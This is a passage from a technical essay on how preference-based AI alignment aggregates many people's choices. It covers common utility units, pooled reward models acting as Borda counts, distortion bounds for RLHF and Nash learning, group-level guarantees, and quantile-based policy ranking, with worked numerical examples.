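In their example, three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their incomes on good 1 and the rest on good 2. Tax A falls on good 1 and tax B on good 2, and both initially raise the same revenue. If good 1 costs twice as much as good 2 at the reference prices, the money-metric losses add up to 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, so B looks better. If good 2 costs twice as much as good 1, the losses are 1.21 under A and 1.44 under B, so A looks better. At current prices the taxes tie. The ranking of the two taxes therefore depends on reference prices,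 which nobody is paying, rather than only on the taxes' effects at current prices.

A developer could also use time as the unit, by asking how many minutes each user would wait for a better answer. Everyone's day has 24 hours, but ten minutes may matter much more to a nurse on a busy shift than to someone on holiday. Giving every user the same number of tokens to spend would avoid differences in wealth and free time, but it would also give everyone the same total influence, however much they cared.

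### Rating scales

People can also rate each response, for example from 0 to 100. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat different people's ratings of a response as samples from one distribution of satisfaction. They use a form of the exponential score, which gives extra weight to low ratings. Someone who marks everything 20 points lower than others would is therefore treated as less satisfied and gets more influence. With a plain average, this habit would not change how responses rank, as long as the same people rated every response, but someone who spread their ratings more widely would have more influence.

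Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how individuals use a scale. The study uses ratings from 1,394 people in PRISM and a single reward model trained on many participants' choices. If r is the shared model's reward for a response, person j's rating is

$$s_j = a_j\,r+b_j+\text{error}$$

The offset b is higher for people who give generous marks, and the slope a is higher for those whose ratings rise more steeply with the shared reward. A person with few ratings provides poor estimates of both, so the method moves each estimate towards the population average. The weight on the person's own slope is

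$$\omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

where τ² is the variance of slopes across people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. More ratings reduce V and so increase the weight on the person's own data. The offset gets the same treatment.

The typical error in predicting a person's other ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with Raj's method. Raj's method therefore reduced the error by 8.58 per cent compared with a single line, and most of that reduction came from the offsets. On a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.66 per cent. The method started to help once a person had supplied about five ratings.

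These are modest but useful gains in predicting ratings. The model's accuracy in predicting which of two responses a person preferred stayed at 68.3 per cent, because a straight line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order. Rating predictions became worse for 28.1 per cent of people. Raj suggests checking the effect on minorities, since the method moves people with few ratings furthest towards the average.

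Better predictions of ratings don't make the ratings comparable as measures of welfare. Suppose Ana's slope is 10, Ben's is 20, and both have an offset of 50. If the shared model gives a response a reward of 2, the formula predicts a rating of 70 from Ana and 90 from Ben. The developer can't tell from the ratings whether Ben just uses more of the scale, in which case his 90 should count the same as Ana's 70, or whether he gets more out of good responses.

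The slopes are also hard to interpret because people value different things. Raj finds that these differences, rather than noise in the ratings, are the main reason slopes vary on PRISM. Someone may have a low slope because they dislike what the shared model rewards. If a developer divided that person's ratings by the slope to correct for cautious use of the scale, they would magnify ratings that might never have been cautious.

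### A unit made from changes to the world

Caradonna and Raines take a more general approach, using as the unit a change that a planner could make to everyone's situation. Money is the simplest example. If each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus some function of everything else, giving everyone t more dollars raises every utility by t. The dollar is then a common unit that can be described without mentioning anyone's preferences.

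They replace the dollars with any family of transformations, φ, that behaves like adding an amount of a good. Adding zero must change nothing, and adding t and then t′ must be the same as adding t + t′. They call such a family a virtual commodity. It is the unit of a person's utility if, wherever the change is possible,

$$u(\varphi_t(x))=u(x)+t$$

This works only if a person always prefers more of the virtual commodity, and if adding the same amount of it to two outcomes never reverses which one the person prefers. Each virtual commodity that meets these conditions determines the person's utility up to a constant. Conversely, every utility function corresponds to at least one such commodity.

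Caradonna and Raines define several people's utilities as comparable if the same virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. By this definition, two people with identical preferences cannot have a common unit if one person's utility is the square of the other's. They show that the money-metric utilities of the three taxed households in their example have no common unit, but the logarithms of those utilities do. That unit is an equal proportional increase in everything a household consumes. Measured in this unit, tax A does less harm.

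A planner who may compare differences in these utilities but not levels, and who otherwise meets conditions like Arrow's, must add the utilities up. This is the earlier result of d'Aspremont and Gevers, and the common unit now gives a reason for comparing the differences.

### How the unit determines the welfare function

With lotteries, a shift in probabilities can serve as a virtual commodity. Suppose a policy gives P, Q and R some probability each, and the planner moves probability to Q, taking a quarter of it from P and three-quarters from R. Per unit of probability moved, user 1 gains 6 − (2.5 + 3.375) = 0.125, and user 2 gains 4 − (0.25 + 3.375) = 0.375. If the planner treats these gains as equal, user 2's original unit counts for a third of user 1's. Taking different proportions from P and R can give a different exchange rate.

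| Probability taken from P and from R | User 1 gains | User 2 gains | User 2's unit counts for | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1/3 | P |
| 1 to 4 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 2 | Q |
| 1 to 5 | 0.583 | 0.083 | 7 | R |

All three changes are valid common units, but each favours a different response. Likewise, the weights in Harsanyi's sum are undetermined because many shifts in probability benefit everyone and each implies its own weights.

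Relative utilitarianism results from treating one particular shift in probability as equally valuable to everyone. Caradonna and Raines consider lotteries over money prizes, where everyone agrees which prize is best and which is worst. Suppose the planner moves probability directly from the worst prize to the best, and this adds the same amount to everyone's utility. Then the utility gap between the two prizes must be the same for everyone, which is the equal-range rule.

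The Nash score comes from a change that multiplies. The planner increases the probability of every prize except the worst in the same proportion, and takes the extra probability from the worst prize. If each person's utility for the worst prize is 0, multiplying the other probabilities by $e^t$ multiplies each person's expected utility by $e^t$ as well. The logarithm therefore rises by t for everyone:

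$$\log\left(e^t u_i\right)=\log u_i+t$$

The sum of these utilities is the sum of logarithms, which ranks lotteries as the Nash score does.

Caradonna and Raines prove that, if people's preferences are varied enough, every common unit for expected-utility preferences is one of these two kinds of change or a combination of them. A combination produces the logarithm of the sum of each person's gain and a constant. Developers get the same formula when they add a constant to each person's reward before multiplying the rewards together.

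Relative utilitarianism and the Nash score therefore differ in their choice of unit. Relative utilitarianism gives equal weight to each person's move from the worst prize to the best, while the Nash score gives equal weight to each doubling of a person's gain. Both then add up the results. Choosing a unit is not enough for maximin, because it compares who is worse off, and a common unit supports comparisons only of gains and losses.

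Developers can describe a change to the system and ask whether it should count as the same improvement for every user, which is a more concrete question than which formula looks fair. Preferences limit the possible answers but do not determine one, so Caradonna and Raines say the choice needs further economic or ethical reasons.

These common units are not meant to measure what people feel. If Ben felt everything ten times as intensely as Ana but made the same choices as he does now, the same units would be available, and under each one a given change would still count equally for both of them.

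Sometimes there is no common unit. In the earlier divided population, where A, B and C are worth (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) to the two halves, any shift in probability that helps one half hurts the other, so no shift helps everyone. If the list also includes a response worth 0 to both halves, moving probability from it to B helps everyone equally and can serve as a unit, even though nobody would choose the added response.

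## What does a single reward model trained on everyone's choices maximise?

To use any of these common units, a developer needs separate rewards for each person. Most developers instead fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, and that model combines people's preferences by a hidden rule.

### Counting wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the rule is. Suppose every pair of responses comes up equally often. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons with y that x wins, and r(x) the fitted reward for x. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled data as well as it can,

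$$\sum_y p(x,y) = \sum_y \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

The left side adds up x's actual wins, and the right side adds up the wins the model predicts. Both sums count a comparison of x with itself as half a win. The right side rises with r(x), so a pooled reward model ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. This is the Borda count described earlier, because a response's position on a ballot depends on how many others it beats.

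If users never make mistakes, each user adds to a response's count the share of other responses they rank below it. Pooling then uses one place in a ranking as a common unit, worth the same to everyone. P, Q and R from the earlier example would tie, since user 1 ranks them P, Q, R and user 2 ranks them R, Q, P. If both users instead choose with a consistency parameter β of 1, Q wins 54 per cent of its comparisons, P 51 per cent and R 44 per cent. The pooled model then ranks Q first, although P has the highest sum across the two users.

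Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for students from poorer families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20 per cent gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but users prefer the answer without it in most comparisons, so training removes it.

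Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the win count and average utility rank responses in the same order if people's departures from the average are equally spread out for every response and unrelated from one response to another. These conditions do not hold for the Pell Grant, where the disagreement is concentrated on one subject. They also show that the two rankings can differ even when, in every pair, most people prefer the response with the higher average utility.

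Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, ranks responses by the same count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that the result can depend on which responses developers compare. In one example, two equally large groups value response A at 6 and 3, B at 1 and 9, and C at 4 and 4. B has the highest average, at 5. A and B are almost tied when compared with each other, but A beats C 57 per cent of the time, while B beats C 52 per cent of the time. B ranks highest overall if C makes up 2 per cent of the responses sampled, but A ranks highest if C makes up 4 per cent. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

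The count can also favour a response that nobody feels strongly about. Suppose a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but medium summaries come first because they win 50.3 per cent of comparisons with either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason chatbots can feel like a "safe average". A supporter of the maximin or Nash score would welcome the medium summary, the only one everybody values above 0. But the same rule removed the Pell Grant information, so it does not reliably protect people who would otherwise get little.

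Labels can disagree because they use different criteria, even when the same person gives them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some labels recorded which response was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness labels gave the harmful answer a higher score than a safe one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for the model trained on both.

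They then trained a model to predict a range of possible rewards for each response, and judged responses by the bottom 1 per cent of that range. This lowered the rate to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Applied to a population of users, the method would work like a softer version of maximin, since a response would score badly if even a few people seemed to dislike it strongly.

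### When strength of preference counts

Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer x to y by 0.1, and 40 per cent prefer y to x by 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1 that means the same for everybody. Average utility is 0.26 higher for y. Whether y also wins most of the comparisons depends on how reliably people choose the option they prefer.

| β | Majority picks x | Minority picks y | x's share of all comparisons |
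|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 69.0% | 43.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 96.1% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 99.97% | 43.9% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 100% | 59.6% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 100% | 60% |

At β = 10, the majority care so little that they mistakenly pick y more than a quarter of the time, while the minority almost never pick x, so y wins. At β = 50, the majority rarely make this mistake, so x wins even though nobody's utilities have changed. The winner changes at a β of about 16. A pooled model therefore learns how strongly people care only from how inconsistently they choose, and this information disappears as their choices become more reliable.

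Even at β = 10, strength of preference counts for less than it should. The minority's preference is eight times as strong as the majority's, but each minority user has only about twice the effect of a majority user. This is because the minority's preference raises their chance of picking y from 50 per cent to almost 100, while the majority's raises their chance of picking x from 50 per cent to 73.

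When people's choices are very unreliable, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the whole range, so the share of wins closely follows average utility, but the differences in that share are tiny. At β = 0.1, x wins 49.35 per cent of comparisons, and a developer would need more than 20,000 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split with 95 per cent confidence.

### How much average utility can be lost

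In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility. In their model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and all users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

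Some loss is provably unavoidable if each user supplies only one comparison, however many users there are. For example, suppose β = 5 and 2.47 per cent of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while all other users value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority pick a over another response 99.3 per cent of the time, and the majority pick the other response 51.2 per cent of the time. Overall, a wins half its comparisons, and the other responses also split evenly against one another.

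The data therefore look like coin tosses and would look the same whichever response was a. With many responses, any method will usually miss it. Response a has an average utility of 0.0247 and each of the others has 0.0098, which is about 2.5 times lower. If the majority's utilities are made even smaller and the size of the minority is adjusted to match, the ratio approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

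The guaranteed distortion is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10, and stays close to β/2 for larger β. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per user.

This is a different problem from comparing utilities between people. Everybody in the example has the same β and a common scale, but average utility still cannot be recovered, because pooling loses track of which choices came from the same person. If each user made two independent comparisons involving a, the same person would pick a both times in 25.6 per cent of cases instead of 25, and enough data would reveal the difference. Most familiar voting rules don't use this information, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still applies to a broad class of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses pairs of comparisons from the same annotator to correct direct preference optimisation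 approximately.

Gölz and colleagues suppose that, 1 per cent of the time, people pick their worst possible response over their best. Then β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Under that bound, a method could still lose up to 57 per cent of the achievable average utility.

The guarantee also depends on where the scale's zero is. In the example with response a, the average utilities differ by a factor of 2.5 but by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone's utilities were 0.5 higher, the ratio would be 1.03. A distortion figure is therefore informative only if a utility of 0 has a definite meaning, such as getting no benefit from the response. The assumption that everyone has the same β matters just as much, because it makes learned rewards comparable between people. The doubts raised earlier about giving everyone the same noise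 apply to this assumption too.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2024 as an alternative to fitting a reward model. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the chance that a random user prefers their policy's response, minus the chance that the user prefers the other's. The method searches for a policy whose response is preferred at least half the time, on average, against every allowed policy.

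The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The method is unrelated to the Nash score, since it uses no baseline and does not multiply people's gains.

With only two responses, the method picks whichever wins more comparisons, so in the 60/40 example at β = 50 it would choose x, just as a pooled reward model would. If each user's less preferred response is worth 0 to them, the average utility is 0.06 for x and 0.32 for y, which is 5.3 times higher. That gap is well within the method's guarantee, which at β = 50 only limits the loss to a factor of 25.

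With three responses, majority preferences can form the cycle described earlier, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Each response then loses to another, but a lottery that gives each a one-third chance is as likely to win as to lose against any of them. Voting theorists call such lotteries maximal, and Peter Fishburn studied them in 1984. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the method's inventors also liked it because it can produce more varied answers than training on a reward.

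Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible distortion. Their proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. At β = 5, the curve's slope is 1.25 where two utilities are equal, and the curve flattens as they move apart. A straight line from there to the largest possible gap, 1, has a slope of 0.493. For a user who prefers x, the curve lies below the steeper line, and for a user who prefers y, the shallower line gives the limit. In both cases,

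$$P(x \text{ over } y)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; 1.25\,u(x)-0.493\,u(y)$$

Because the right side is linear, the same inequality holds for averages over all users. It also holds if x and y come from two policies. Suppose x comes from the policy the method finds, and y comes from the policy with the highest average utility. The first policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least 0. Its average utility is therefore at least 0.493/1.25, or 39 per cent, of the highest possible. The inverse of that fraction, 2.53, equals the lower bound.

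The proof for a pooled reward model uses the inequality twice, so the guarantee is the square of that number, or 6.4 at β = 5. The true worst case may be better, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always worse than for Nash learning, and at least about twice as bad when β is large.

### When training limits how far the model can move

The gap can become much larger when developers limit how far the policy may drift from the reference model. Consider an example adapted from Gölz and colleagues, with β = 10. Out of every thousand users, 999 value response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while the remaining user values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Response a therefore has about 100 times the average utility of b, and users choose it in 73 per cent of direct comparisons between the two.

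But suppose c appears in the data 2,000 times as often as a or b. Nearly all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c. Response b wins 0.10 per cent of these, thanks to the few users who love it, and a wins 0.06 per cent. The pooled model therefore gives b a higher reward than a.

This would be harmless if the policy could always answer c, which has by far the highest reward. But if the reference model almost never produces c, the limit on drift may rule that out while still letting the policy shift freely between a and b. Training then moves it towards b, which has an average utility of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a. Nash learning compares the policies that the limit allows, so it uses the direct comparisons between a and b and favours a. Its guarantee at β = 10 remains 5.0. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case for standard training under such a limit grows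 exponentially with β.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model produces. It analysed a version of standard training that cuts off extreme rewards. In a typical case, the distortion of this version grows roughly in proportion to β times the logarithm of the largest mismatch. If there is no mismatch, the distortion grows in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning, though possibly with a larger multiplier.

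This makes the exponential result much less worrying in ordinary practice, because developers commonly have people compare responses from the same model they later use as the reference. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses could reintroduce the mismatch.

Leaderboards have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to votes from many users with different tasks. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore have a much lower average utility than another on the list. Chatbot Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and Gölz and colleagues prove that when pairs are not drawn independently, the loss in average utility can be unlimited in the worst case. They have not shown that Chatbot Arena's actual rankings suffer from this.

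### Different lotteries for different groups

All these guarantees are about the average over the whole population, so a method can satisfy them and still serve a particular group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on the groups a user belongs to, which a chatbot might learn from the user's account. It measures each group's distortion against the best single lottery for that group.

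Running Nash learning separately on each group works only if the groups don't overlap, because a young coffee expert belongs to two groups but can receive only one lottery. The method of Brodkey and colleagues therefore keeps a lottery for each group and gives every user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups. After each comparison, it moves those lotteries towards responses that win, and gives more weight to a lottery that would have done better than the mixture. Brodkey and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is larger if one of the groups is small.

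A group's distortion can be much lower than the guarantee if its members want the same thing. It approaches 1 if nearly all of them share a favourite response that the limit on drift allows. It can fall below 1 because the benchmark gives everyone in the group the same lottery. For example, if half a population values two responses at (1, 0) and the other half at (0, 1), any single lottery has an average utility of ½, while giving each half its favourite achieves an average of 1.

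Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six overlapping groups they studied were everyone together and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons, and measured welfare with the ratings of people left out of training. A second test used ratings of six answers that a language model gave to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

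| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries that depend on groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Each response equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The first two rows use the same procedure, so most of the improvement comes from treating groups differently. Choosing a coffee at random also served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. The group method had only a small advantage over random choice for coffee. A version of it trained on randomly chosen pairs did slightly worse than random choice at the two highest noise levels tested. In the main test, the simulated choices contained no mistakes, so the theory offered no guarantee, but the group method still worked well.

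Testing a policy against ratings left out of training is better than checking whether it predicts more choices, because ratings show how strongly people prefer an option and choices don't. If everyone in a group doubled their ratings, the group's distortion would stay the same, because both averages in the ratio would double. But if only some members did, they would have more influence, as with the rating scales discussed earlier.

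### Following the majority on each pair

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep a single reward model and no record of who made each choice, but add an assumption about how people disagree. They first give a different explanation for the bias of ordinary pooling. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the differences in features between the compared responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled model learns an average of people's weights that counts people less if their choices are more predictable. How much a person counts depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability of their choice. This is 0.20 for someone who picks a response 73 per cent of the time and 0.01 for someone who picks it 99 per cent of the time.

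Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, because the discount grows only in proportion to the strength of those preferences. Their conclusion that pooling ends up ignoring the people who care most is therefore stronger than the formula implies. The 60/40 example shows the same levelling off, since each minority user still has one vote at β = 50.

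The added assumption is that people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so that deviations of equal size above and below it are equally common. The response with the higher average utility then always wins most comparisons. If the groups in the 60/40 example were the same size, the average preference would be 0.35 in favour of y, and each group would differ from it by 0.45, in opposite directions. y would then win 50.3 per cent of comparisons even at β = 50. With the original 60/40 split, the assumption fails, and at β = 50 the response with the lower average utility wins most comparisons.

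The sign estimator uses this by choosing rewards that put as many compared pairs as possible in the order people chose. Ordinary fitting also matches the size of each majority, which depends on how people disagree as well as on the average. Matching only the order is harder to compute, because a tiny change in a reward either reverses a pair or has no effect. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the sudden jump with a steep curve. The method requires no new data, and they prove that with enough comparisons it recovers the direction of the average weights, and therefore the right order of responses, but not the unit.

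In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest a related change, taking a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model. They prove that if one response beats every other by majority vote, it then gets the highest reward. They add that standard training already has this property when each pair has only one label, as is common. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person, who may not agree with most users. Without symmetry, even a true majority can prefer the response with the lower average utility, as in the Pell Grant example.

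Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities to these probabilities and treated those utilities as the truth. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights was 63 degrees with ordinary pooling and 41 with the sign estimator. Ordinary pooling ranked 12 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8 per cent for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than sorting people into two, three or five groups and learning a reward for each.

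These are useful gains from a small change, especially since the simulated people's utilities were not symmetric. But the test could not detect errors in comparing utilities between people, because the researchers used the same β for everyone when converting probabilities into utilities. If some simulated people were only more decisive than others, the average that the sign estimator was trying to recover already included their apparently stronger preferences.

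## What can be ranked without a common unit?

An evaluator who distrusts every proposed common unit can still rank some systems. One option is to use only each person's ordering of the possible policies. Another, which Amartya Sen proposed in 1970, is to accept a ranking only if it holds at every plausible exchange rate between people's rewards.

### Ranks in a space of policies

Policies can choose at random, so there are infinitely many of them and nobody can list them in order. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, instead measure how much of the space of policies a person likes less than a given policy. If $U_i(\pi)$ is person i's expected reward from policy π, the policy's rank for that person is

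$$F_i(\pi)=\frac{\text{volume of policies } \pi' \text{ with } U_i(\pi')\le U_i(\pi)}{\text{volume of all policies}}$$

The possible lotteries over three responses to a prompt, P, Q and R, form a triangle with one response at each corner. User 1 prefers Q to the lotteries in 27 per cent of the triangle's area, and user 2 prefers it to those in 86 per cent. Multiplying a user's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change these percentages, because it doesn't change which of any two lotteries the user prefers.

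The ranks still depend on more than the order of P, Q and R. If Q were worth 9 to user 1 instead of 6, it would still come second, but user 1 would prefer it to 82 per cent of lotteries. The method therefore keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's values and discards only the unit and the zero point.

Voting rules can then use the ranks. A continuous version of the Borda count adds them up and, in this example, gives the three responses the same totals as the equal-range rule, so Q comes first. No lottery does better than Q.

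Alamdari and colleagues also adapt a fairness standard from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023). A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone likes it at least as well as a share q of all policies. The max-quantile rule selects the policy with the highest q. For each trial value of q, it calculates the reward each person needs and checks whether any policy gives everyone the reward they need. In the example, the rule selects a policy that answers Q 79 per cent of the time and P 21 per cent, and each user prefers it to 54 per cent of lotteries.

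### Why everyone can get at least 1/e

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves

$$q=\left(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-1}\ge\frac1e\approx 0.37$$

where ℓ is the number of combinations of a situation and an action. With one prompt and three responses, ℓ is 3 and the guarantee is 4/9, or 44 per cent.

The proof uses the average of all policies, which is the centre of gravity of the space. In the triangle, this policy gives each response a third of the time. The policies a person likes exactly as much as the average one form a straight line through the centre, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its volume on each side. Everyone therefore likes the average policy better than at least that share of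 the others, however many people there are and whatever they want. In the example, the share is 54 per cent for user 1 and 45 per cent for user 2.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose ten people each object to a different one of ten responses and are indifferent among the rest. Any policy must give at least one response a probability of 10 per cent or more, and whoever objects to that response likes the policy better than at most 39 per cent of the alternatives. (Alamdari and colleagues use the opposite example, in which each person wants a different response. That doesn't establish the limit, since each of ten such people would like an even lottery better than 61 per cent of policies.)

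The guarantee is much harder to prove when the items cannot be split. For people with arbitrary tastes, Babichenko and colleagues reached only 1/(2e), or 18 per cent, and had to assume an unproved conjecture in combinatorics. Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026), in *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible*, raised this to 1/e under the same assumption. They also proved a guarantee that needs no conjecture, but it compares each person's items with a much smaller random bundle. For ten people sharing 1,000 items, the version proved for groups of any size uses a bundle of 0.4 items on average, compared with an equal share of 100.

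### Monitoring five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspector who monitors five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident. At each step the inspector can return one warehouse to normal by visiting it, while the others may get worse. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points whenever one of them has an incident and the inspector is elsewhere. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of people, so with five people, one person's penalties could be 20 times as large as another's.

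The researchers estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten instances. In one scenario, five people each cared about a different warehouse. In the other, ten people cared about random sets of warehouses. The approval rule in the table picks the policy that the largest number of people prefer to 90 per cent of policies. The Gini index is 0 when everyone does equally well and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's results.

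| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90 per cent approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Continuous Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The utilitarian rule almost ignored one person. The egalitarian rule, which maximises the lowest reward and then the next lowest, also did badly. Both rules favoured people with large random factors, because the rewards here are losses, and larger losses count for more in a sum and make a person look worse off.

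But the way Alamdari and colleagues scored the outcomes favours methods that ignore scale. They first rescaled everyone's rewards to the same range, which treats the random factors as meaningless, whereas the utilitarian and egalitarian rules had to treat those factors as real differences between people. If a factor of 5 meant that someone really suffered five times as much, ignoring it would be a mistake.

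If the factors are meaningless, a developer could remove them with the same rescaling and then take the sum or the minimum. Alamdari and colleagues did not test those versions, or maximising the product of the rescaled rewards, which would have had the highest Nash welfare by definition. The experiment shows that ignoring scale helps when the scale is arbitrary, but it cannot show that ranks work better than ordinary normalisation.

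### What counts as a share of all policies

Ranking also requires a measure that counts equally for everyone, here a share of the policy space. That share can be a poor guide to how satisfied people are. Suppose 1,000 people each want a different one of 1,000 responses. An even lottery gives each person a 0.1 per cent chance of getting the response they want, yet each prefers this lottery to 63 per cent of policies. If one person's chance rose to 1 per cent, that person would prefer the policy to more than 99.99 per cent of the alternatives. Under the continuous Borda rule, raising the chance from there to 100 per cent would add almost nothing to that person's score for the policy.

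The volumes also depend on how developers list the responses. If they add a reworded copy of R to the example, the share of the time that the max-quantile policy answers P falls from 21 to 7.5 per cent. This favours user 2, even though the policy never gives either version of R. Halpern and colleagues describe how to fix the same weakness in pooled reward models by giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but someone must still decide how to measure closeness.

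Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, make the choice of measure explicit. They want to pick a statement that a divided group can share, and they weight possible statements by how often a language model produces them. Their standard is the proportional veto core, which Alamdari and colleagues also adapt to policies. A group with 30 per cent of the people can veto a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 70 per cent of what the model would produce. (The practical version allows a small margin, ε.)

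To find an acceptable statement, Chooi and colleagues draw a sample of statements from the model, then repeatedly pick a person at random and remove the statement that person likes least, until one statement is left. The required sample size grows roughly as 1/ε² and does not depend on population size. In tests on preferences simulated by a language model, some familiar voting rules chose statements far outside the core.

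Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. The minority can veto the insult even if a slight majority likes it. But a slanted model gives the side it favours more veto power. If 80 per cent of its statements favour side A, then the 30 per cent of people who prefer A can veto every statement for side B. The other 70 per cent cannot veto a statement for A merely because they prefer B, since only 20 per cent of the statements are for B. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the distribution of statements broadly acceptable, and suggest generating statements from the viewpoints of randomly chosen people in the population.

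Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, count pairs of items instead of policies. They study rules that score items by a weighted sum of features. Each person's weights form an arrow, and only its direction affects how the person ranks items. Suppose 70 per cent of people want the opposite of what the other 30 per cent want. Averaging arrows of equal length gives a rule that ranks every pair as the majority does. The paper's "angular mean" minimises the sum of squared angles to people's arrows, so it points 54 degrees away from the majority's arrow and 126 degrees away from the minority's. If items vary equally in every direction, the majority then agrees with 70 per cent of the pairwise rankings and the minority with 30 per cent.

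In three real datasets, people agreed enough that the ordinary average was also proportional. The angular mean did better when the data were selected for more disagreement. However, every pair counts equally, so a minority could get its way on 30 per cent of the pairs but on none of those it cares about most.

Other work on shared statements keeps numerical utilities. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each person by a personalised language model and treat the probability it gives a statement as that person's utility. Their lottery over statements maximises the Nash score, so multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant would not change the lottery. To choose a single statement, they maximise the lowest log-probability, which compares people directly. If one person's model spreads its probability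 thinly over many statements, that person will look badly served by all of them and get more influence over the choice.

### Rankings that hold at every plausible rate

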